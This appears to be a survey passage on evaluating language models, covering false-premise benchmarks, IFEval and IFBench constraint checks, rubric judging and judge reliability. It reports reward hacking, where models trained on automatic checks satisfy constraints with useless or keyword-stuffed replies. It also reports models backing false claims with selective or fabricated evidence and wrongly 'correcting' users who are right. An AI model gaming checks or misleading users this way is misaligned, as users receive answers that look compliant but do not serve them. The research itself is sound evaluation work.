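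Newer tests vary how firmly the user believes the false claim. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into prompts at five levels of belief. For a claim that magnets cure arthritis, the prompts would range from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. A model judge labelled each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral, and only disagreement counted as correct when the claim was false.

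With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. When the prompt demanded an article, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%, though a model that wrote the article was following the user's instructions. These results date from December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on false claims. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the models had selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained outright fabrication. A claim-by-claim check would catch fabrications more easily than the selective use of true facts.

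Arena describes BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense. Three model judges grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. The share of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48%. None of these are the latest models. The benchmark contains no sensible questions, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%.

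The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that it raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 points. Arena found that it often lowered the rate of pushback, and suggested that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 collection of 20 datasets that includes questions with false premises, found that reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average.

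### The cost of correcting too often

A model that looks for errors in every question will also "correct" users who are right. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) measured this on four benchmarks, including CREPE. A model judge scored each response from 1 to 5. For questions with a false presupposition, 1 meant that the response ignored or reinforced it, and 5 meant that the response clearly identified it and explained the error. For ordinary questions, 1 meant that the response wrongly tried to correct the user, and 5 meant that it made no attempt to.

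In almost all settings, methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on ordinary ones, so the mix of questions can determine which method scores higher overall. Suppose that answering directly scores 2.0 on questions with false presuppositions and 4.8 on ordinary ones, while a method that looks for errors scores 4.5 and 3.0. The method that looks for errors has the higher average if half the questions contain a false presupposition (3.75 to 3.4), but answering directly has the higher average if only 13% do (4.4 to 3.2).

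Wang and colleagues set the share of questions with false presuppositions at 13% because they found them in about 13 of 100 real questions to chatbots. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 21%, and they acknowledge that it may be higher in fields such as medicine and law. At 13%, answering directly was the best method. However, their score for ordinary questions measures only whether the model wrongly corrected the user, so a wrong answer could still get a 5.

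They traced the problem to the step that checks each presupposition. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. At those rates, if 13 of 100 presuppositions were false, the model would reject about 12 false ones and 60 true ones. On simple questions built from a database, it accepted 76% of the true presuppositions. A benchmark without ordinary questions would not detect these false rejections.

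### Hedged claims

Suppose a response says, "The bridge probably opened in 1931, and Ada Lund designed it." Lund did design it, but it opened in 1932. An evaluator can treat "probably" in at least three ways:

- Remove it. The claim becomes "The bridge opened in 1931", which is false, and precision is 50%.
- Exclude the hedged claim. Only the claim about Lund remains, and precision is 100%.
- Keep it. A bridge that opened in 1932 does not prove that 1931 was improbable on the evidence available, so this claim alone cannot settle whether the model was right to say "probably".

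Evaluators who remove hedges before checking claims penalize a hedged error as heavily as a confident one. If they exclude hedged claims, a model can raise its precision by adding "probably" to every claim it is unsure of. If they keep the hedges, they need many examples to check whether claims marked "probably" are true about as often as the word suggests.

Kim and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes hedged errors. Liu and colleagues' definition also excludes them, unless the hedge gives a probability that can be checked. *UNCLE* (2025) found that the established tests of long answers did not examine whether responses expressed uncertainty or whether they did so accurately. A reported factual precision may therefore depend on how the splitter happened to treat words like "probably".

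Keeping hedges attached to claims is possible in practice. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) had a language model extract the phrases that expressed uncertainty about each medical finding, though the model sometimes extracted phrases about severity, measurement or time of onset instead. Some hedges change what a sentence claims. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) lists "up to" as a hedge in a sentence about a grant of "up to NIS 4,000" (Israeli shekels). If the grant paid someone NIS 3,000, removing "up to" could make a true sentence false.

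### Whether models grasp implied meaning

A model judge can score implied content only if it can work out what a reader would infer. Pan and Kehler, in *Pragmatic Competence in LLMs*, tested whether models infer unstated causes. For example, "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" suggests that she detests them because of their behaviour, while "Melissa detests the children who live in La Jolla" doesn't suggest a reason. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reported a reason almost only where people would infer one, but GPT-3.5 often reported one where people would not. Even a judge that can make these inferences needs to see the whole sentence, because splitting the first example into "Melissa detests the children" and "the children are arrogant and rude" would lose the implied cause.

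A judge must also recognise when a sentence is meant only literally. *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities with PaCE, a benchmark of more than 3,000 pairs. Each pair puts the same sentence in two contexts, and the model chooses between an implied and a literal meaning. For example, "War is war" implies that war is cruel when a pacifist says it in a speech, but is meant literally when a logic professor uses it to illustrate that everything is identical to itself.

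All nine main models were less accurate in the literal contexts, by between 5.5 and 18 points. Li and colleagues call this error "pragmatic hallucination", although it is a misreading and need not involve a false statement about the world. The direction of the error depends on the sentence type, as these results for two models show. Each cell gives accuracy first in the contexts that call for the implied meaning, then in those that call for the literal one.

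| Type of sentence | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar implicature, such as "some" | 82.7% / 94.0% | 86.7% / 95.3% |
| Ironic criticism | 100% / 64.0% | 100% / 64.0% |
| Presupposition of "realize" | 87.8% / 42.9% | 98.0% / 34.7% |
| Presupposition of a time clause | 89.0% / 26.0% | 100% / 22.0% |

A judge with these weaknesses would sometimes miss that "some" suggests "not all", and would often find presuppositions where the context rules them out. Telling the judge to read literally does not solve this, since that instruction raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 74.3% to 83.1% in literal contexts but lowered it from 84.7% to 57.0% in the others.

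Ten people without linguistic training did far better on a sample of 200 items, scoring 95.5% for implied meanings and 97.0% for literal ones. But they were told to interpret the literal contexts strictly, and the models' standard prompt didn't include this instruction, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between people and models in those contexts. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write the contexts, which are more artificial than most text a judge would grade.

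The wording of the judge's question may matter too. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* found that language models are better at intuitive judgements than at judgements in the terms of linguistic theory. This suggests asking a judge whether a reader would conclude that the beach is open, without mentioning implicature or Grice's maxims.

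### Whether people agree on implied content

Evaluators have good reason to stick to stated content because people draw different conclusions from the same text. If two graders cannot agree on what a response implies, it seems unfair to penalize a model for it. Van Deemter himself expects substantial disagreement if annotators look for half-truths and withheld information in essays. In a pilot study of advertisements, he and his colleagues encouraged annotators to overlook claims such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a customer would struggle to prove them false in court. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, are cautious about ambiguity in general. Their method, Claimify, extracts a claim only when there is high confidence in the correct interpretation.

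Agreement among annotators varies by task. In a pilot of 200 PaCE items, three experts reached a kappa of 0.78, which is fairly high. The final benchmark keeps only items on which all three agreed, which excludes the ambiguous cases an evaluator would meet in ordinary text. Agreement on CREPE was harder to reach. Yu and colleagues examined 44 errors by people who had worked without the top comment, and attributed 43% to inherent disagreement, either over what the question meant or presupposed, or over whether the false presupposition was important enough to correct. One question was how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether it presupposes that boards handle day-to-day business.

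People seem to agree more when they judge a response against a claim that someone has already written down. When three annotators labelled 400 responses for Sathyanathan and colleagues, at least two agreed on 397. This is a lenient standard, since only a three-way split fails it, but the model judge also matched the majority closely, with an F1 score of 0.93. An evaluator can use the same format for implied content by listing the false beliefs that would do the most harm before seeing any responses. For the question about Marl Bay, graders would then only have to decide whether a reply would lead a parent to believe the beach is open.

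## Instructions that a program can check

A verifiable constraint is a requirement that a short program can test, such as a word limit, a required keyword or output in valid JSON (a format in which programs exchange data). A few lines of code can check whether a reply has more than 50 words, whereas judging whether the reply would lead a parent to believe that a beach is open takes some understanding of people. Because such checks need little computing power and give consistent results, developers use them to train models as well as to test them.

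### IFEval

The best-known benchmark of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 25 types of constraint in nine groups, and the table gives one example from each.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Use a given word N times |
| Language | Write the entire response in a given language |
| Length | Write at least, around or at most N words |
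| Content | Add a postscript |
| Format | Use exactly N bullet points |
| Combination | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it |
| Letter case | Write everything in lowercase |
| Start and end | Put the whole response in double quotation marks |
| Punctuation | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues built the prompts in four steps:

1. They added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request, such as "write an essay".
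2. They used a language model to find illogical prompts, which they removed. A prompt might, for instance, ask for five paragraphs in under 20 words.
3. They used a language model to rephrase each prompt, so that a model could not succeed just by recognising a stock wording.
4. They checked and edited every prompt by hand.

This produced 541 prompts. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 of them have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, which makes 834 constraints in all.

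Each constraint has settings, such as "at most" and "20" for a word limit, and a function that returns true or false for any text. Suppose a prompt reads, "Tell the volunteers that the book sale has moved to Saturday. Use at most 20 words, include the word 'parking' and do not use commas." A model replies, "The book sale has moved to Saturday, so please use the parking spaces behind the church." The first function counts 16 words and the second finds "parking", so both return true. The third finds a comma and returns false. The reply satisfies two of the three constraints, so it scores 67% per constraint. It scores zero per prompt, because a prompt counts only if the reply satisfies all its constraints.

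*DRIFTLENS* called these two ways of counting "loose" and "strict", but in IFEval those words describe which versions of the response the program checks. Strict scoring checks only the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks seven edited versions, made by removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and it counts a constraint as satisfied if any version satisfies it. If a model writes "Sure, here is the message:" on a separate line above a message with no commas, the reply fails the no-comma rule under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring.

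Loose scoring can also pass replies that should fail. Zhou and colleagues note that a response that breaks a word limit can still pass if removing its first line makes it meet the limit. The program also tests each constraint separately, so a reply can pass them all even if no single version of it satisfies every one. For example, if "parking" appears only in the first line and the rest of the reply has exactly 20 words, the full reply satisfies the keyword rule and the shortened one satisfies the word limit.

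An "IFEval score" could be any of four numbers. In November 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of the constraints and 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring, and 85.4% of the constraints and 79.3% of the prompts under loose scoring.

### How constraints compound

If a model satisfies each of n constraints independently with probability p, it satisfies all of them with probability pⁿ. At 95% per constraint, the chance of satisfying all ten of ten constraints is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

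| Success per constraint | All of 3 | All of 10 | All of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 2% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 45% |

GPT-4's results on IFEval fit this formula well. It satisfied 83.6% of the individual constraints. If its success on each constraint were independent of the others, it would satisfy 76.4% of the prompts, and it actually satisfied 76.9%.

The formula overestimates success on longer lists of instructions. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that p, the success rate for individual instructions, also fell as the number of instructions rose. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports a similar problem in programming, where even the best models satisfied a single added instruction less than 90% of the time, and most advanced models fell below 50% with three or more.

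*Instruction Capacity* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, almost no response was free of violations, however the researchers presented the rules. Even a model with an independent 95% chance of following each rule would follow all 80 only about 2% of the time. A score per prompt is therefore hard to interpret without the number of rules and the success rate per rule.

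### IFBench and overfitting

By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many.) *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most models had overfitted, meaning they had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint rather than a general skill at following instructions. Some developers had encouraged this. For example, the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes generating training data from IFEval's constraint types.

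Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, with 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts. The requests come from real chatbot conversations that the team had kept out of public datasets, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. One constraint is "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences." Another requires every Nth word to be in French.

Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench, and the open model Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. This gap is weak evidence of overfitting, because the team deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. Their training experiments provide stronger evidence. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to a model's training data raised its IFEval score but changed its IFBench score much less. Models trained on one range of values,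 such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20, also did worse than models trained on the same range as the test.

Newer models do better on IFBench in tests by Artificial Analysis. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind the benchmark, published the results in May 2026.

| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
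| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

Ai2 said at the time that IFBench had not saturated, meaning it still separated strong models from one another. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index because of saturation, though it still tests new models on it. The top score has barely moved since, and Grok 4.3 at medium reasoning effort leads with 83.3% on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page.

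The Claude scores are odd because Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index in May. One possible reason is that a model can break a constraint in order to answer the request well. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Any reply that satisfies the constraint will be a poor recipe, and many models write a good one instead.

### Training on the checks

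A program that can score a reply can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each prompt, the program awards points for the constraints each reply satisfies, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues used this method on an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B, which scored slightly lower than the finished model. They trained it on IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The table shows its scores before this training and after each of two versions of the training. AlpacaEval 2 uses a model judge to rate the quality of replies to general requests.

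| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward from checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward from checks and a quality score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The skill learned from the checks partly carried over to new constraints, but the quality of ordinary answers fell by more than a third. One prompt combined a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit with requirements for at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several unrelated keywords. An overtrained model kept repeating the keywords in bold. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases like this, where a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

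For the last row of the table, a second model rated each reply that satisfied at least one constraint. A good rating added 1 to the reward and a poor one subtracted 0.5. This restored most of the lost quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on checks raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a model judge's average rating of how well the replies answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

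Their remedy, CALIF, needs no second model to rate the replies. Before training, the original model writes two replies to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without them. CALIF then measures how probable the original model finds each reply given the request alone. These two values mark out a range:

- If a new reply falls within the range and satisfies at least one constraint, it earns a small bonus.
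- If it is less probable, it earns only the points for its constraints, because it may have drifted away from the request.
- If it is more probable, it earns nothing, because a model can raise this measure by repeating predictable phrases.

With CALIF, the average IFBench score rose to 34.6%, and the quality rating was 4.59, slightly above its starting value. The score rose less than half as much as it did with training on the checks alone, but that training lowered quality.

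Other developers use a judge. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives no reward unless a reply fulfils the intent behind the instruction. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) found that training only on a model judge's preferences did as well on IFEval as reinforcement learning with automatic checks, so a model can score high on IFEval without being trained on the checks.

### Ten versions of each prompt

A user who wants at least 400 words might phrase the request in many ways, and a dependable model should cope with all of them. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, a paper published at the ACL conference in 2026, tested this with IFEval++. They used a language model to write nine variants of every IFEval prompt, three of each kind:

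- Rephrasing: the same task and constraints in other words.
- An added distractor: an extra requirement, compatible with the others, that the program does not check. For example, the prompt might also ask for a blank line between paragraphs.
- Reconfiguration: a small change to the constraint or the task, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400".

Only the first kind is a pure rewording. A second automated step removed faulty variants and flagged some of IFEval's original prompts. Many of the flagged prompts were flawed or ambiguous, and the team corrected them.

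For k versions of a prompt, reliable@k is 1 if the model passes all k and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over the 541 groups. These results are for five of the 46 models, with strict scoring per prompt.

| Model | Original prompts | All ten versions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
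| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

The models' ranking also changes. Gemma 3 27B ranks 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but seventh on all ten versions.

Some of the fall is expected because ten prompts give a model ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 passed each version 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in only 66% of the groups. It actually passed all ten in 78.4%, so its failures cluster on particular requests. The fall therefore shows that models are inconsistent, but not that the variants are harder than the originals.

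Rewording alone seems to matter least among the kinds of variant. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of groups, the original and the reconfigured versions in 88.7%, and the original and the versions with distractors in 86.5%.

A model's compliance with word limits can be erratic. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts and varied the word limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. With Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail, even though any reply that meets the first limit also meets the second.

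When a program can check the constraint, a simple remedy is to generate several replies and keep one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B did better on all ten versions than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. A company that needs valid JSON can do the same in its own software, though this takes extra computing.

### Generating constraints from a grammar

IFEval and IFBench have fixed lists of constraint types, which developers can train on. *LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead generates constraints from a small formal grammar. Each constraint has three parts: a procedure that locates the relevant text or counts something in it, a relation that specifies the comparison, and a value to compare the result with.

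| Instruction | Procedure | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write exactly five sentences | Count the sentences | = | 5 |
| Write more than three sentences in the second paragraph | Select paragraph 2, then count its sentences | > | 3 |
| End the last sentence with "soon" | Select the last sentence | ends with | "soon" |
| Do not use "very" in any paragraph | Select every paragraph | does not contain | "very" |

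To check the second instruction, the program splits the response into paragraphs, splits the second paragraph into sentences and compares their number with 3. If a rule covers every paragraph, the response fails the rule when any one paragraph breaks it.

The grammar blocks meaningless combinations. For example, comparisons such as ">" apply only to counts, so the grammar cannot produce an instruction that a sentence be "greater than 5". Templates turn each rule into an ordinary sentence. Then a language model, followed by human experts, removes unclear or contradictory instructions.

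LexInstructEval has 1,243 instructions in English and 1,232 in Chinese. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in November 2025, with 70.2% under strict scoring and 49.8% on the hardest instructions. Adding nested steps to one instruction usually lowered scores more steeply than adding more instructions to the prompt. A rule about the first word of the last sentence of the third paragraph is thus typically harder to follow than several rules about the whole response. IFEval contains few nested rules, which may be one reason models score higher on it.

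### Artificial constraints and useless replies

One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so a reply that named the wrong person would pass, as would the single word "Hello".

Current models sometimes give replies like this. Yoon and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench's requests with and without the added constraints, and three model judges rated how well each reply answered the request. One constraint required exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but got a quality rating of 2.00 out of 10. Its reply to the same request without the constraint got 9.33. Models that scored higher on the constraints tended to give lower-quality replies, and adding constraints reduced quality most for the models with the highest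 scores. A model may therefore rank high on IFBench partly because it meets constraints at the expense of the answer, much as a biography may score high on factual precision because it says almost nothing.

Many of the constraints are also artificial. Few users want a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem contrived. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) calls the prompts in IFEval and IFBench unrepresentative of what deployed systems receive. Its researchers extracted constraints from real requests inside a company and wrote programs to check them. About a third of the sampled requests produced usable tests. These tests concerned JSON more often than IFEval's do, checking for example which fields the output contains and what values each field takes.

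Even these checks are not perfectly exact, because a program needs a rule for what counts as a word or a sentence, and the period in an abbreviation such as "Dr." can look like the end of a sentence. Ren and colleagues found that their program agreed with human experts on 97% of 500 verdicts. An error rate of 3% matters little when the best model scores 70%, but if the best model scored 96%, it would be nearly as large as the 4 points left to gain.

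The main argument for these tests is that they isolate precision. A 60-word reply clearly breaks a 50-word limit, whereas two graders may disagree about whether a reply is "friendly". Dong and colleagues defend not checking content on the grounds that a reply must satisfy the constraints to follow the whole prompt. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, at least when the constraint does not conflict with the request. Success on an artificial constraint is also better evidence of a general skill, because a model is unlikely to have practised an odd rule that a grammar has just generated.

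Newer benchmarks are designed to keep these advantages and also test the content. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes LIFT-Bench, in which a model writes a document from an outline and most constraints apply to one section. For example, a section on the history of the ice hockey world championships must trace their origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Software generates the outlines and constraints from Wikipedia topics, so an evaluator can produce a new set at any time. A program checks the word count and the language, while a model judge checks the content, which counts for most of the score. A document that meets every formatting rule but has no real content scores close to zero. The model judge is less reliable than a program, since its verdicts matched those of human annotators with an F1 score of only 0.73.

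## Instructions that need a judge

No program can reliably tell whether a letter is reassuring, whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old, or whether a safety notice covers the main risks. Evaluators score requirements like these by breaking a request into yes-or-no questions, called criteria, and having a person or a model judge answer each one about the response. The list of criteria for a request is its rubric.

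### From a request to a rubric

An early benchmark of this kind, *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), has 500 instructions and 2,250 criteria. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its rubric has eight yes-or-no questions, including whether every review is one sentence long. One expert wrote each instruction and its criteria, and a second expert had to agree that they were clear.

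InFoBench's score is the percentage of criteria, pooled across all instructions, that get a yes answer. The best of six models, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 89.4%. All six did best on content and style, and worst on numbers and on linguistic requirements such as using a particular dialect. A judge that was lenient about style would also produce this pattern.

Evaluators could instead ask for one overall mark, but people agree less on those. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first with a mark from 1 to 5 and then by answering the criteria. Qin and colleagues used each set of results to decide which model in each pair had done better, or whether the two had tied. The experts' agreement on these comparisons, measured by kappa, was 0.28 with overall marks and 0.53 with criteria, which is still only moderate. One of the simpler requests was for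 a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and people don't agree on what counts as helpful.

Here is an invented request: "Write a note to parents about Friday's trip to the climbing centre. Sound reassuring, cover the main risks, tell them what to pack and leave out the cost." A model replies:

"Dear parents, on Friday your children will visit the climbing centre. The main danger is a fall, but every child will wear a harness and a trained instructor will hold the rope. Please pack lunch and trainers. The £12 fee includes all equipment."

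| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Does the note address parents? | Yes |
| Does it give the day and the place? | Yes |
| Does it sound reassuring? | Yes |
| Does it warn about falls? | Yes |
| Does it warn that loose hair or jewellery can catch in the ropes? | No |
| Does it say what to pack? | Yes |
| Does it leave out the cost? | No |

The reply meets five of the seven criteria, so it scores 71% under an average rule and zero under an all-or-nothing rule. The user never mentioned hair or jewellery, so someone had to decide what "the main risks" are. If the rubric had listed only falls, the same reply would have met five of six criteria and averaged 83%.

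To score several responses together, an evaluator can calculate the percentage of all their criteria that were met, as InFoBench does, or calculate a percentage for each response and average them, as FActScore does with claims. Averaging gives a short rubric as much weight as a long one.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends making each criterion the smallest unit that is still meaningful, because splitting a request more finely can give partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong. For example, if one criterion is that a budget states a total and another is that the total is right, a budget with a wrong total earns half the marks.

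### AdvancedIF, ComplexConstraints and MultiChallenge

Three newer tests use rubrics that people wrote or edited for each prompt.

| Test | Prompts | Criteria | What counts as a pass | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | 6 to 10 per prompt on average, depending on the category | Meeting every criterion | GPT-5, 77.9% (November 2025) |
| ComplexConstraints | 75 | 1,559 in all | Meeting every criterion | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 73.7% (late 2026) |
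| MultiChallenge | 273 | One per conversation | A yes to that question | GPT-6.1 Sol, 82.0% (late 2026) |

For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had human experts write every prompt and its rubric. The same person wrote both, which helps the rubric match what the writer meant to ask. The team kept only prompts that had caused a model to fail, so the scores measure performance on difficult requests. One of the three categories consists of single requests with at least six instructions each. Another tests whether a model still follows instructions from earlier in a conversation. The third tests whether it follows the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user writes anything.

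The all-or-nothing rule makes these categories hard to compare, because their rubrics differ in length. The last column below estimates GPT-5's success rate on a single criterion, assuming criteria are independent and every rubric has the average length.

| Category | Average criteria | GPT-5, all criteria met | Implied success per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single complex request | 7.4 | 86.9% | 98% |
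| Earlier instructions | 6.1 | 73.9% | 95% |
| System prompt | 9.8 | 72.8% | 97% |

GPT-5 scores almost the same on earlier instructions as on system prompts, but its implied failure rate per criterion is about 5% for earlier instructions and 3% for system prompts. The overall scores are close because the rubrics for system prompts are longer.

Surge AI, which supplied AdvancedIF's experts, now argues that leading models have largely mastered simple, independent and explicit requirements. Its own benchmark, ComplexConstraints, adds requirements that depend on one another, apply only under certain conditions or are left unstated. In one prompt, the owner of an Indian restaurant needs a weekly staff schedule. Some employees have religious restrictions on handling pork, and a competent manager would know not to assign them to prepare it. Another prompt asks for office purchases on a £3,000 budget,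 with a cap of £500 per person for everyone except the boss.

An expert wrote each prompt and rubric, a second expert reviewed them, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. On 3 June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page now lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen first with 73.7%. If the scoring rule is unchanged, that rise reflects a small improvement per criterion. The prompts average about 21 criteria, so if success on each criterion were independent of the others, the top model's success rate per criterion would have risen from about 96% to 98.6%.

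The six models on the page score between 70.1% and 73.7%. With only 75 prompts, a score of about 70% has a sampling margin of roughly ten points either way, so the ranking at the top means little.

Comparing scores across the two scoring rules can also make a weak model look strong. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 900 similar prompts and raised its score on unseen ones from 57.9% to 73.4%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score is about the same, but it is the share of prompts on which the model met every criterion, while Qwen's is the average share of criteria met. If a model had an independent 73.4% chance of meeting each of 21 criteria, it would meet all of them on about 0.2% of prompts.

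MultiChallenge tests longer conversations. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, reported a best score of 41.4% at launch, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page, AI agents drafted the conversations, people edited them, and the team kept those on which at least three of six leading models had failed. There are four categories:

- Instruction retention: following an instruction from the first message throughout the conversation.
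- Inference memory: using details the user mentioned earlier, such as a nut allergy when the user later asks for dessert recipes.
- Versioned editing: revising a text through several rounds of changes.
- Self-coherence: staying consistent with earlier responses instead of agreeing with whatever the user says.

In the latest Scale Labs results, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 82.0% (±4.2 points) and Gemini 4 Argon scores 78.7% (±5.3 points), so their margins of error overlap. Editing was the hardest category in March 2026. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reported a best score of 57.5% on editing, compared with 82.0% on inference memory.

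### How often the judge is right

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. On InFoBench, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 89% of the criteria for 50 instructions. The majority of three crowd workers agreed with the experts on 84%. GPT-4 cost about $19 and the experts about $1,400.

GPT-4's verdicts were less dependable for comparing models. When Qin and colleagues used them to decide which of two models had answered an instruction better, or whether the two had tied, the results agreed with the experts' verdicts only 59% of the time. In most of the disagreements, either GPT-4 or the experts found a tie while the other picked a winner. GPT-4 and the experts picked opposite winners in only 3% of comparisons. A benchmark with hundreds of instructions can average out such errors if they are random, but not if they favour one model. The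 judge was an older version of GPT-4 and the top-ranked model was a newer one, and the study did not test for this kind of bias.

AdvancedIF uses OpenAI's o3-mini as its judge. Measured against human verdicts, o3-mini's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.72. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.52 with the same prompt and 0.73 after training on human verdicts, so a judge's reliability depends heavily on the model and its training.

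When a response must meet every criterion to pass, a judge's small errors add up. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response to a prompt with 21 criteria would pass only 65% of the time (0.98²¹). At a 5% error rate, it would pass 34% of the time. The recent ComplexConstraints scores therefore suggest that its judge seldom rejects criteria that a response meets. The scores do not show how often the judge overlooks a failure, which would let a response that misses a single criterion pass.

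The wording of the criteria can matter more than the choice of judge. When Scale Labs gave model judges a whole MultiChallenge conversation and asked them to evaluate the response, the judges agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Agreement rose to 93% when the judges instead answered a specific question written by a person. For the user with the nut allergy, the question is whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. The judge then doesn't have to track the allergy through the conversation, which the tested models tend to fail to do. However, the benchmark has to exclude any conversation whose question is too hard for the judge.

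In a ComplexConstraints example, one criterion told a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to "his heart". The author fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. Mehta and colleagues describe a procedure for finding such problems:

1. The author grades a sample response by hand and checks that the judge agrees.
2. If it doesn't, the author looks for an ambiguity in the criterion and rewrites it.
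3. The author edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

For factual criteria, the author also includes the right answer so the judge doesn't have to rely on memory. Even careful rubrics need correction. In early 2026 Scale Labs revised 54 MultiChallenge tasks, about a fifth of the benchmark, to make them less ambiguous. It also switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, which Gupta and Siegel say raised agreement with people by more than five points. Scores from before and after the revision are therefore not strictly comparable.

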